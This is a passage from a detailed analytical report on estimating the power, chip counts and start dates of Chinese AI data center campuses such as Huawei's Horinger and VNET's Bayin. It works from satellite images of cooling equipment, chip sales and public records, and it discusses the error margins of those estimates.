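The cooling overhead is slightly above 1 because power supplies and lighting also give off heat, so the cooling plant has to be somewhat larger than the servers alone would require. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. An error in peak PUE doesn't affect an estimate of IT power based on the cooling plant, but it does affect one based on a substation's capacity. A 300 MW substation would support 250 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2, but only 214 MW at 1.4.

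For example, one building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. If the cooling overhead were 1.1, the building would have 191 MW of IT power, and at a peak PUE of 1.2 its facility power would be 230 MW.

A permit for the Omaha building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute through the towers, which Epoch AI converts to almost exactly the cooling capacity that the model predicts. The standard conversion from flow to heat assumes that the towers cool the water by 10 degrees Fahrenheit. If they cooled it by 15 degrees, the same flow would carry away 50% more heat. The check therefore shows that the model predicts a tower's rated size well, but it is weaker evidence of how hard Google runs the towers.

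### From megawatts to chips

The next formula divides IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated draw of the chip alone. Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the server. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at a factor of 1.14, covers the remaining IT equipment in the building. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip. Multiplying by 1.14 gives about 1.45 kW per chip, roughly twice the 700 watts of the chip itself.

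For chips from other makers, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by a combined factor of 1.74, which it takes from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 rack. Huawei builds its servers differently, so the factor could be somewhat wrong for Ascend chips.

The formula requires knowing which chip the data center uses. Some owners announce it. When they don't, Epoch AI looks at which chips the company was buying and assumes they went into service one quarter after the sale. For example, it would assume that a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

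The last step converts chips to H100e. An H100 can do 1.979 million billion 8-bit operations per second, so the analyst adds up the peak 8-bit performance of all the chips and divides by that number.

If the owner has published the number of chips, analysts can calculate IT power from it. Epoch AI trusts that estimate more than one based on cooling, but Chinese owners seldom publish chip counts.

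### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling equipment at Huawei's campus near Hohhot, where cooling towers serve the halls built for AI. It currently estimates that the campus has 170 MW of IT power in three operating buildings, with 42 MW in Building 1, about 45 MW in Building 4 and about 83 MW in Building 5.

Those figures already account for empty racks. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus. Huawei's share may differ from the district average. If all of Huawei's racks were full, the same buildings would have about 224 MW of IT power in use.

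Epoch AI converted power into a number of chips by estimating, from Huawei's chip sales, what the company could have installed by the time each building opened. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, the result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Dividing 170 MW by those 113,000 chips gives about 1.5 kW per chip. ChinaTalk's figure for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, comes to 1.56 kW per chip, so the assumed power per chip is reasonable. This doesn't confirm the number of chips, because Epoch AI calculated that number from the power.

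A 910C has about 76 percent of the peak 8-bit performance of an H100. The 105,000 chips are therefore equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s, and the 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000. According to Xataka, this is 7 percent of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had supplied enough silicon for about 1.05 million 910Cs. The number assumed at Horinger would be a tenth of that. Epoch AI also assumes 910Cs at the VNET campus in Ulanqab, where its H100e figure implies about 160,000 of them, so the two campuses together would hold a quarter of the supply. That is possible, but assuming 910Cs at more and more Chinese data centers would soon exceed the supply.

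Xataka also gives 286 MW for Horinger, and TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio* repeats the figure. Both articles summarise the same analysis by Epoch AI, so they count as one source. In both, 286 MW is the capacity of four buildings with dense cooling, only three of which are operating. Epoch AI's directory lists an expected 216 MW of IT power once the fourth, Building 2, opens at the end of 2026.

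The remaining 70 MW is probably the discount for empty racks. If 216 MW is 76 percent of full capacity, full capacity is 284 MW, which matches 286 MW within rounding. In that case, 286 MW would be the IT power of four buildings with every rack in use. It could also be facility power, because it is 1.32 times 216 MW, and 1.32 is an ordinary peak PUE. The published numbers don't show which is right. Either way, 286 MW is not the power of the chips running today, and dividing it by 1.5 kW would give about 190,000 chips, two-thirds too many.

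Epoch AI checked its estimate against a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. With their racks three-quarters full and a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the four buildings would need 259 to 302 MW, which the substation could just supply. It could not supply 286 MW of IT power, which would require at least 343 MW in total. This supports reading 286 MW as facility power, unless Huawei plans to add transformers.

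The generators could run the servers in all four buildings, but not the whole cooling plant at the same time. This isn't a concern, because Epoch AI notes that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power than they would need at full load. The two checks are too imprecise to distinguish 170 MW from 200 MW, but they make it very unlikely that the campus is running at 500 MW.

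Official figures for the district allow another rough check. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) quotes documents that put the AI capacity installed in the Horinger New Area at 146,000 petaflops. Each 910C delivers 0.78 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so Huawei's 105,000 chips would supply about 82,000 petaflops, or 56 percent of the total, leaving a plausible amount for the carriers and banks next door. If Huawei were running 190,000 chips, they would account for the district's entire capacity. The comparison assumes that officials counted 16-bit operations, as they usually do for AI capacity, and that they counted honestly.

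### Zhangbei, with the same power and less than half the compute

Alibaba's campus in Hebei has almost as much power as Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates the Alibaba campus's IT power at 169 MW but its computing capacity at only 32,000 H100e. The difference in capacity between the two campuses comes almost entirely from the assumption about chips.

Epoch AI assumes that Alibaba uses the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export limits. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* gives the H20's peak 8-bit performance as 296 trillion operations per second, against 1,980 trillion for the H100, so an H20 counts as 0.15 H100e. Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data lists 213,211 H20s at Zhangbei. Alibaba would therefore have nearly twice as many chips there as Huawei has at Horinger, but 40 percent of Huawei's computing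 capacity.

The rooftop fans would look the same if the halls contained different chips from those assumed, but the computing capacity could be quite different. The same 169 MW could run Ascend 910Cs totaling about 86,000 H100e, or about 121,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* gives a Meta campus in Utah a capacity of 151,000 H100e on 133 MW, and at that ratio Zhangbei would have about 190,000 H100e.

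The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for the three Chinese campuses with its estimate for a Google site in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

| Campus | IT power | Chips assumed | Capacity | Capacity per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 81,000 H100e | 480 H100e |
| VNET Ulanqab | 221 MW | Ascend 910C | 123,000 H100e | 560 H100e |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 H100e | 190 H100e |
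| Google Omaha | 237 MW | Google's own chips, several generations | 199,000 H100e | 840 H100e |

Horinger and Ulanqab differ by 17 percent in capacity per megawatt, even though Epoch AI assumes nearly the same chips in both. Its figures work out to about 1.5 kW per chip at Horinger and 1.4 kW at Ulanqab. The older 910Bs explain a little of the gap, and the rest seems to come from different assumptions about how much power a 910C needs. Applying the Ulanqab figure to Horinger would give the campus about 94,000 H100e.

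ChinaTalk did a similar comparison for a hypothetical 400 MW data center. After subtracting the power for cooling, ordinary processors and storage, it had 312 MW left for AI systems, enough for 2,154 of Nvidia's GB200 racks or 520 of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems. The Huawei version would hold about 200,000 chips and the Nvidia version about 155,000. But *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, from Tom's Hardware, puts the 16-bit performance of Huawei's 910C chip at about 0.3 times that of the Nvidia chip. The Nvidia version would therefore have about 2.5 times the peak capacity.

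Cost estimates don't help to identify the chips either. Epoch AI lists both Horinger and Zhangbei at 6.4 billion dollars because it estimates cost by multiplying IT power by 38 billion dollars per gigawatt, whatever the hardware.

### What an H100e leaves out

Even a correct chip count would not show how useful a campus is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same definition of H100e as Epoch AI, and warns that peak operations are an incomplete measure. This limitation matters for Chinese sites.

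H100 equivalents (H100e) don't show which types of arithmetic a chip supports. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit floating-point format, which the Ascend 910C doesn't support directly. The 910C's 8-bit rating is for whole numbers, which suit running a finished model better than training one. A developer who had to train in 16-bit on the 910Cs at Horinger would get about the performance of 41,000 H100s running in 8-bit, half the headline figure. Huawei says its newer Ascend 950 does support 8-bit floating point. Epoch AI's projection for Building 6 nevertheless counts each 950 as only about half an H100, less than the older 910C, so an analyst relying only on H100e would conclude that Huawei was installing worse chips.

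The other reason is memory speed, since chips often wait for data. ChinaTalk assumes that a large training job does about 200 operations for every byte it reads from memory. On that assumption, an H100 and a 910C are nearly equal in 16-bit training, at 670 and 640 trillion operations per second. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35, but its processor would limit it to 148 trillion operations per second.

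The H20 does much better at running models for users, because memory speed usually limits how fast a chip can generate text. On memory speed alone, Alibaba's 213,000 H20s would match about 250,000 H100s. So Zhangbei, with the same chips and 169 MW, might be a small site for training models but a very large one for serving them. This matters in the search for a national project because a state that wanted one huge training run would have little use for a campus full of H20s.

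### How large the errors are

Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that gives an 80 percent range of about 121 to 238 MW. If the chip assumptions were exactly right, the corresponding range for computing capacity would be 58,000 to 113,000 H100e.

The tests behind this figure are limited. Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model was nearly perfect in both. In other cases it compared the model with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on that reference data, and says the largest error was higher before the tuning. A model usually does worse on sites it wasn't tuned on, and Chinese cooling equipment probably differs more from the American examples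 than those examples differ from one another.

The specifications also leave more room for error than the tests do. Depending on how the operator runs it, a cooling unit could remove twice as much heat as the model predicts, or half as much. The climate of Inner Mongolia probably makes the estimate too low, because cooling towers work better in cool, dry air. The average temperature in Horinger is 6.7 degrees, so a tower there could remove more heat than the same tower in Mississippi. Operators also install spare units in case some break down, and the analyst counts these too, which raises the estimate.

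The same company probably ordered similar towers for all three of Horinger's buildings, so if the model overestimates one building, it probably overestimates the others. Adding up the estimates therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the error, because the mistakes may not cancel out.

Using several sources improves a power estimate. For one building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI made six estimates of facility power from reported figures, cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Chinese campuses rarely allow so many independent checks. An analyst can often estimate the size of an open-air American substation from its transformers, but Chinese substations tend to be indoors, so the rating has to come from a document. The voltage alone isn't enough. ABC Color describes workers building a 220-kilovolt substation for China Mobile's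 data center in Horinger, but a substation of that voltage could supply anything from about a hundred megawatts to several hundred.

The factor of 1.4 applies only if the analyst has identified the cooling equipment correctly. Epoch AI's analysts had not done so when they estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin. Their cooling-tower model assumed that each fan removed heat by evaporating water, but the machines only blew air over dry coils. ChinaTalk uses 400 MW for the same site, so the estimate was nearly four times too high.

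An error that large was easy to notice, but an estimate of 90 MW for a hall that really used 30 MW would not have looked wrong.

Analysts are likely to meet the same problem in western China, where water is scarce. Inner Mongolia has about 2 percent of the country's water, so operators there have good reason to choose dry cooling. Many already appear to do so, judging by Xinhua figures reported by ABC Color. Data centers in Ulanqab used 1.54 million cubic metres of water in 2025. Evaporating a cubic metre removes about 680 kilowatt-hours of heat, so evaporating all of it would have removed only about 120 MW on average. VNET's campus alone, which uses chillers, had 221 MW of IT power by the end of that year. An analyst who sees large fans on a roof in Ulanqab should therefore check for dry coils before using the cooling-tower model.

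### What the roof hides

The chip type can change the estimate of computing capacity by a factor of six, as at Zhangbei, while the power estimate is usually right within a factor of 1.4. Estimates based on sales records are least reliable when a company has several suppliers or reasons to hide one. Whether the 2025 reports about banned Nvidia chips in the western deserts are correct depends on the type of chip installed there.

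A rack layout photographed before the roof goes on sets an upper limit on the equipment, but the owner may leave many racks empty. For Horinger, Epoch AI uses a figure of 76 percent of racks filled, which is an average over 62 projects at different stages, and individual operators vary. The head of Xuanwu Zhisuan, a company that rents out computing there, told reporters that it installs only what customers have ordered, plus 10 percent for peaks.

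Racks full of chips may also be idle much of the time. Tencent estimated that Chinese computing centers use their AI chips less than 30 percent of the time on average, according to ABC Color. Capacity estimates don't account for this idle time. They are appropriate for judging what a government could do with the chips in an emergency, but they would overstate how much AI work China is doing now.

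Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips at the VNET campus in Ulanqab, but marks both as speculative. Cooling equipment serves a whole building, and many buildings have several tenants, so it doesn't show how much computing capacity each tenant has. At a data center in Atlanta where xAI rents part of the space, Epoch AI instead relied on local government documents, which listed about 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older chips. Landlords in Inner Mongolia don't have to file such documents.

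Even a single tenant may run many workloads at once. Epoch AI warns that a data center isn't necessarily devoted to one training run and that its owner can divide it among users. The 81,000 H100e at Horinger could be training one model for Huawei or serving thousands of its cloud customers. Satellite images alone can't show which, though knowing this would help more in judging whether there is a consolidated effort than finding another 50 MW would.

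### Heim and Pilz against the satellites

Heim and Pilz's 2024 objection applies to estimating a data center's power consumption as well as the number and type of its chips. They asked whether satellites could track the spread of computing power, which is harder than tracking construction.

The Federation of American Scientists' study, published after Epoch AI released its database, acknowledges that satellite images can't show chips or other indoor equipment. It argues only that satellites can independently verify construction and give broad estimates of capacity. Its author helped annotate images for Epoch AI's database, so the study partly defends work the author contributed to.

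Heim and Pilz are right about the type of chip, and nothing published since has weakened their case. Epoch AI's method gets the type from sales records and company statements, not from the image, and a wrong guess can outweigh every other error in the calculation.

Satellite images alone rarely establish how many chips a Chinese campus has, because calculating the number requires knowing the chip type, which analysts usually have to assume. The images can still provide a useful upper limit. For example, a site with 20 MW of cooling can't be running 100,000 H100s, even if its owner claims it is.

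The Federation has the better argument on power, with one qualification. In its own example, xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Epoch AI's calculations gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity was 300 MW. The study calls such estimates broad and highly variable. But the Omaha and Horinger estimates suggest that a careful analyst can estimate power to within a factor of two, which is good enough to tell a 100 MW campus from a gigawatt one. Heim and Pilz wrote a year before Epoch AI launched its database, so they couldn't have judged its results. The qualification is that they were writing about the power a site consumes, and the cooling plant shows only what it could consume, since a half-empty building has the same chillers as a full one.

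The Federation's best evidence is about construction, which Heim and Pilz's three points barely address. Visible equipment can also show that a statement is false or incomplete. In Memphis, photographs from a hired aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at the Colossus site, although xAI's permits covered 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained. A satellite image with high enough resolution could have shown the same thing.

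Satellite-based estimates are less reliable in China than in the United States because less supporting data is public. In Memphis, the local utility published the capacity of the substations, and xAI announced how many chips it had. At Horinger, analysts have to estimate most of those numbers. A sceptic could accept the estimate of 170 MW there, to within a factor of 1.4, and still reasonably doubt the estimate of 81,000 H100 equivalents.

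## Dating construction and the start of operation

Chillers and fans show how much power a campus could use, but not when it opened or whether it is running. Analysts work that out by comparing images taken weeks or months apart. They can usually date land clearing to within days and a building's completion to within a month or two. The day the servers start is much harder to find because almost nothing changes outside.

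### What an image can date

The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages for analysts to follow: site clearing, data hall planning, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning. Commissioning means testing the power and cooling systems under load before the servers depend on them.

Free Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to date land clearing, but dating the foundations and steel requires higher-resolution images. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the foundations appeared as a dark layer, probably asphalt or a waterproofing membrane, which crews then covered with paler concrete slabs. The steel appeared as thin lines on top. Once the roof is on, images show only the equipment added outside, such as generators and cooling towers, and commissioning leaves hardly any visible trace.

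The order of construction stages varies. At VNET's campus in Ulanqab, one building had all its chillers in May 2026 but still lacked its roof. An analyst who took the chillers as a sign that the building was nearly ready to run would have dated the start of operation months too early.

An image gives a limit and not a date. If the last image without a feature dates from day *a* and the first image with it from day *b*, the best guess for when it appeared is halfway between, and the error is half the gap either way:

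date = (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2, plus or minus (*b* − *a*) ÷ 2

Building 4 at Huawei's Horinger campus did not seem to be running at full capacity on 5 March 2026, but it was in operation on 12 May. It probably reached that stage around 8 April, the midpoint between those dates, give or take 34 days. Building 5 still needed some work on 12 May and was running on 18 August, which gives an estimate of 30 June, give or take 49 days.

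Epoch AI dates the start of operation at each building to the first image in which its analysts saw it running, so these are the latest possible dates. The campus's IT power is recorded as rising from 87 to 170 MW on 18 August, but the increase could have happened as early as mid-May.

Subtracting one such date from another makes the error larger. By Epoch AI's dates, Building 5 started 98 days after Building 4, but the images are consistent with a gap of anywhere from a few days to 166 days.

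### VNET's Bayin campus

Work on VNET's Bayin campus in Ulanqab began in late March 2024, when crews cleared the land for the first two buildings. By 5 February 2025, five buildings were under construction, and none had a complete roof. Epoch AI dates the structural completion of Building 1 to April 2025, Buildings 2 and 5 to August, and Building 4 to September. It assumes that fit-out, the installation of servers and electrical equipment, then takes three months for each building. The table also shows the resulting dates for a six-month fit-out.

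| Building | Structure complete | Running, three-month fit-out | Running, six-month fit-out | IT power added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2025 | July 2025 | October 2025 | 38 MW |
| 2 and 5 | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 | 133 MW |
| 4 | September 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 | 50 MW |

If fit-out took three months, the campus had 221 MW of IT power at the beginning of December 2025. If it took six months, the campus had 38 MW. Epoch AI counted all four buildings as operational based on an image from 5 March 2026, which is consistent with either assumption. The 221 MW figure is therefore fairly safe for spring 2026 but uncertain for the end of 2025.

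Epoch AI also says that the eastern buildings each took roughly a year from clearing to operation. By its own dates, Building 1 took 15 months and Building 2 took 19, so a year is right only if counted from when work on each building began. Building 3 has taken even longer. Its final roof was being installed in August 2025, at the same time as Building 4's, but Epoch AI did not list Building 3 as operational in March 2026, and the campus total had not changed by May.

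The western buildings, numbered 6 to 9, are taking longer. Crews cleared that land in late 2024, and by the middle of 2026 none of the four was structurally complete, so each is on course to take about two years. The record doesn't show why. VNET may have been waiting for customers, chips or a power connection, and all three would look the same from above. Further north, crews had cleared land for two more buildings by November 2025 and begun the foundations by March 2026.

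Epoch AI projects 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027, though it notes that the nine buildings may not all be running until early 2028. Such projections assume that crews keep working. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, according to Epoch AI, crews stopped work on the second phase in January 2025, which no one could have predicted from earlier images.

### Huawei's buildings at Horinger

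Huawei cleared all the land for its Horinger campus in October 2023 but has put up the buildings one or two at a time. Building 1 was running by June 2025, 20 months after the clearing. Building 4 took 31 months to start running and Building 5 took 34. Construction of Building 3 had not started by August 2026, almost three years after the clearing, so the amount of cleared land doesn't reliably show how much capacity will start running soon.

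Epoch AI therefore counts from the start of work on a building's shell, and finds that buildings take about two years on average to reach operation at nearly full capacity. For Building 6, the only new one under construction in August 2026, it averaged that figure with the 550 days it estimates for a similar Huawei building in Wuhu, which gives a date of 17 February 2028. Using either figure alone would move the date by about three months, so it is only approximate.

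Comparing a building with an earlier one at the same stage of construction can give a better forecast. In late March, Building 8 at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, looked much as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI expected Building 3 to be operational in April, seven months after the September image, so it expected Building 8 to be operational in early November. The method works best when the same contractor repeats the same design, as Huawei may be doing in the southern zone.

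Analysts can also date a building from documents. The local government announced that a "completion acceptance filing" for Building 2 had gone through around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI took this as the end of structural work and added three months to estimate that operation would start in late December. But in a satellite image from 7 June, the building already looked structurally complete, with some construction equipment still around it. Adding three months to that date would have given early September. The equipment suggests that work was still going on in June, so the analysts had reason to prefer the document, but this choice made the estimated start date for 46 MW more than three months later.

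### Envision's Galaxy campus

Galaxy, another campus in Ulanqab, belongs to Envision, a Shanghai company that makes wind turbines and batteries. The site was farmland with a small village in July 2025, according to Lebanon24's summary of a satellite image study by Al Jazeera's open-source unit. Data Center Map's *Envision Galaxy Campus* gives a construction period of April 2025 to December 2027, so work probably started at least three months late.

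Envision (2026) announced the commissioning of the campus on 6 August 2026. Global Times (2026) reported that the campus had been "completed and put into operation" that day, which went further than Envision's announcement. Envision described what the building would deliver "once fully operational" and did not say how much power was available at the opening. The rest of the campus was still a busy construction site in September, according to *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (2026), a report by Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

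Sources differ on the size of the first phase. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* puts it at 120 MW, already allocated to two Chinese technology companies. Tan and colleagues also give 120 MW and say that Envision delivered it in August. Lebanon24 says customers received the first phase, with close to 200 MW, in late October.

It is more likely that Envision delivered 120 MW in August and more by late October than that 120 MW is IT power and 200 MW is facility power. The second explanation would imply a peak PUE of 1.67, which is too high. Most large sites are between 1.2 and 1.4, and Galaxy should be near the bottom of that range because it has no central chiller plant. Tan and colleagues describe an 800 MW campus in four phases, an average of 200 MW each, so Al Jazeera's analysts may have meant a full phase where the August reports meant the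 part that was ready. No source states this explicitly. Until someone counts the cooling units in images from August and November, 120 MW is the safer figure for the opening and 200 MW is a reasonable upper limit for the end of October.

The sources also disagree on total capacity. Envision gives over 2 GW, while Tan and colleagues give 800 MW. Envision also says the finished facility could support a million AI accelerators. At 1.4 to 1.5 kW of IT power each, they would need about 1.4 to 1.5 GW, which fits a 2 GW site but not an 800 MW one. The million-accelerator figure therefore probably refers to a later expansion, although Envision's announcement could easily be read as describing the building that had just opened.

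"Delivered" is also ambiguous. When Oracle said it had delivered buildings at Abilene, Epoch AI assumed that the chips were installed and ready, because Oracle owns them. At Galaxy, Envision owns the building and the customers presumably bring their own servers, so a delivered hall could be empty.

### Build times compared

Most published build times use different start and end points, so the table gives both for each. The American figures, except the one for the shell of Colossus 1, come from *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025).

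| Project | Counted from | Counted to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Building 1 | Land clearing | Assumed operation | 15 months |
| Huawei Horinger, Building 1 | Land clearing | Signs of operation | 20 months |
| Envision Galaxy, first 120 MW | Farmland in an image | Announced opening | 13 months at most |
| Stargate Abilene, about 200 MW | Start of project | Capacity ready | 15 months |
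| xAI Colossus 2, about 200 MW | Purchase of a warehouse | Chillers in place | 5.5 months |
| xAI Colossus 1 | Existing factory | First chips running | 122 days |

xAI's 122 days for Colossus 1 in Memphis is the best-known record, but the company moved into a vacant factory and so skipped the clearing, foundations, steel and roof. Colossus 2 began the same way. xAI bought a warehouse of a million square feet on 7 March 2025, and by 22 August Ontiveros and colleagues could count 119 air-cooled chillers outside. They compare this with Abilene, where the builders had to start from bare ground.

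Envision also started from a field, and took about as long as the builders at Abilene did for a larger first phase. Tan and colleagues say Envision delivered the phase within a year and at a fifth of American costs, and they call the speed astonishing. It was faster than the industry norm of 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning given by the Federation of American Scientists, though that norm includes design work. The pace was in line with the fastest private projects in the United States.

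Tan and colleagues expect Envision to finish all 800 MW by the end of 2027. Envision built its first phase at about 9 MW a month. Meeting that date would require building the remaining 680 MW at about 40 MW a month, more than four times as fast, although crews were already working across the site in September. Images from the first half of 2027 should show whether the roofs and cooling equipment are on schedule.

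GlobeSt reports that Epoch AI's range for large sites is just over one year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Those are mostly gigawatt-scale projects, and Epoch AI tracks when work starts on each one, when it first has an electrical load and when it reaches a gigawatt. The range therefore can't be compared directly with the time to a first building of 38 MW. A fair comparison for Horinger and Bayin would have to wait until the campuses are much larger, and Horinger may never reach a gigawatt.

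### Company claims against dated images

The most careful published test of a builder's claims comes from outside China. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the Emirates, said it had broken ground at Ajman on a site for 20 halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists found that a satellite image from the day before was consistent with this, but fenced construction yards were already there in May, before any announcement.

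Khazna next said, on 21 April 2025, that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that crews had not finished the foundations. Images from August show that the steel was still at best nearly finished and that the eastern end of the building had bare foundations. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but on the usual meaning, the company's claim was at least four months early.

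Khazna had also promised to open by the third quarter of 2025. In the April statement, it moved completion of an initial phase to December 2026, 26 months after the groundbreaking and well within the industry norm. The Federation suggests that companies may care more about marketing at the start of a project and become more realistic later. This evidence comes from one site and one company, but Envision's August 2026 announcement fits the pattern.

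VNET also seems to have given a start date that is too early. Zhou Yiguang, an executive at the company's Ulanqab base, told reporters that the first phase of its cluster there had been in operation since October 2024, according to Global Times. In February 2025, no building at the Bayin campus had a complete roof.

But he was probably talking about a different site. The article has separate photographs of an existing VNET cloud computing center in Ulanqab and the construction site of a new one. Zhou said he first scouted the site in 2022, but VNET didn't sign its agreement with the city for Bayin until March 2024. The planned area of about 73 hectares might cover both places, in which case "first phase" would mean the older center. An analyst could settle this by using the photograph to locate the existing center and finding a satellite image of it from late 2024. Until then, the claim can't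 be used to dispute Epoch AI's dates for Bayin or to show that VNET builds faster than they suggest.

### Signs that a hall is running

Epoch AI's analysts usually look for more than one small sign that a data center is operating. They judged Building 1 at Horinger to be operational because its structure was finished and some of its cooling tower fans had colored smears. A satellite camera records different colors a fraction of a second apart. Still objects line up in every color, but a turning fan blade moves between them, which leaves colored fringes.

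Evaporative cooling towers blow out warm, damp air, which turns to mist in cold weather. In the image of 5 March 2026, mist seemed to hang above some of the towers on Building 1, but there was none above Building 4. Both buildings had the same weather, so the difference probably reflects how much their cooling systems were running. Epoch AI also noticed a crane over Building 4 and concluded that the building was not yet operating at full capacity. This test is much weaker in summer, when a running tower may give off no visible mist, and the August assessment of Building 5 relied on the fans.

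Vapour is a poor sign of operation for much of Ulanqab in any season. Global Times reports that VNET's cloud computing center uses cold outside air for nearly ten months a year and sprays water only on the hottest days. A hall like that could run at full power all winter without producing visible vapour.

Epoch AI treated the cars parked in front of Building 4 in May 2026 as support for its other evidence. The Federation of American Scientists gives vehicles little weight, since they only show that staff are probably on site. The crews who install servers also drive to work, so a full car park may mean the building is still being fitted out.

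A thermal image would be the most direct evidence that a data hall is running, but there is no mention of one in Epoch AI's records for Horinger and Bayin.

None of these signs measures how heavily the servers are being used. Satellite images don't show fan speed, and commissioning crews run the fans to test them before the servers arrive. Each image also shows only one moment. The Federation therefore considers optical images much better for tracking construction than operations. For the same reasons, a lack of visible activity is weak evidence that a hall is empty.

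### Fit-out, empty racks and idle chips

A hall may be called "operational" when the owner has power and cooling ready, when the customer has filled the racks, or when the chips are doing useful work. Ontiveros and colleagues warn of a lag between when a data center is ready and when its chips are. Epoch AI accounts for this lag by allowing three months for fit-out, and for the empty racks at Horinger by applying a 76 percent occupancy rate.

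Two buildings at Horinger partly test the three-month figure. Building 5 was not quite structurally complete on 12 May 2026 and was running by 18 August, so its fit-out took 98 days at most. Building 4 was complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, and by June crews had mostly finished the paving and landscaping around it, yet it was still not fully running in March 2026. Adding three months to the February date without noticing the missing towers would have put the start of full operation most of a year too early.

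Building 1 provides no test of the assumption. Images show it complete on 24 February 2025 and running on 11 June, but it may have reached each stage well before the image was taken. The 107 days between the images are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the time from completion to operation.

The 76 percent is an average for all of Horinger, including older halls that have had years to fill. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) quotes a taxi driver there who recalls many of the complexes appearing in the past four or five years, before Huawei's. A new building may be much emptier at first. If Huawei had filled only 40 percent of Building 5's racks by August 2026, the building would have been using about 44 MW instead of 83 MW, and the campus about 131 MW instead of 170 MW.

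Provincial totals give some reason to suspect this. Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS of AI capacity in spring 2026 and 363 EFLOPS of total capacity in August, according to El Español, a difference of 86 EFLOPS. If buildings 4 and 5 were stocked with the Ascend 910Cs that Epoch AI assumes, they would have supplied about 64 of those EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. That would leave 22 for all other operators in the province during a building boom. Either Huawei had installed fewer chips by August than Epoch AI assumes, or officials had not yet counted them all.

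Filled racks can also stand idle. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review, citing two Chinese outlets, reported that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. Companies with little experience of training models had set up many of the centers for that purpose, while demand was moving towards running finished models for users. Tencent's later estimate that installed chips work less than 30 percent of the time also suggests low use, though it measures something different. If both the Horinger occupancy rate and the Tencent figure applied to one building, its chips would do less than 23 percent of the work that the building's full capacity allows.

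Tan and colleagues cite their own data to dispute that Inner Mongolia's data centers are largely empty. They visited the region and track more than 1,000 Chinese facilities, but they sell that data, and the published part of their report doesn't include the occupancy figures. Their example, Galaxy, gives their claim some support, because Envision is building all four phases to order for two internet companies. Halls that have a customer before construction starts are less likely to stand empty than the ones that worried reporters in 2025.

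They also say that returns on Chinese data centers are thin and that many listed companies enter the business to raise their share price, which gives those companies a reason to keep building without customers. Local companies in Horinger told El Español that demand is growing strongly, but they have racks to rent and would have an incentive to say so even if it weren't.

Electricity use is harder to exaggerate. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Global Times, and the estimate for 2026 is 9 billion. Those totals equal average draws of about 490 MW and 1,030 MW. Halls that were mostly switched off could not have used so much. But the totals include older cloud centers, and idle servers still draw power, so the totals don't measure how much of the electricity went into AI.

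The city's electricity figures allow a rough check on Bayin. If the four buildings there ran at 221 MW of IT power all year with an average PUE of 1.2, they would use about 2.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026. Based on Epoch AI's dates, they used about half a billion in 2025, so the campus would account for about 40 percent of the city's expected increase, which is plausible for one of its largest new sites. If the city's actual total for 2026 is far below 9 billion, either the new campuses opened later than their owners announced or the tenants have not switched on all of their chips.

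## Checking the 2025 reports of Nvidia-equipped sites in Xinjiang and Qinghai

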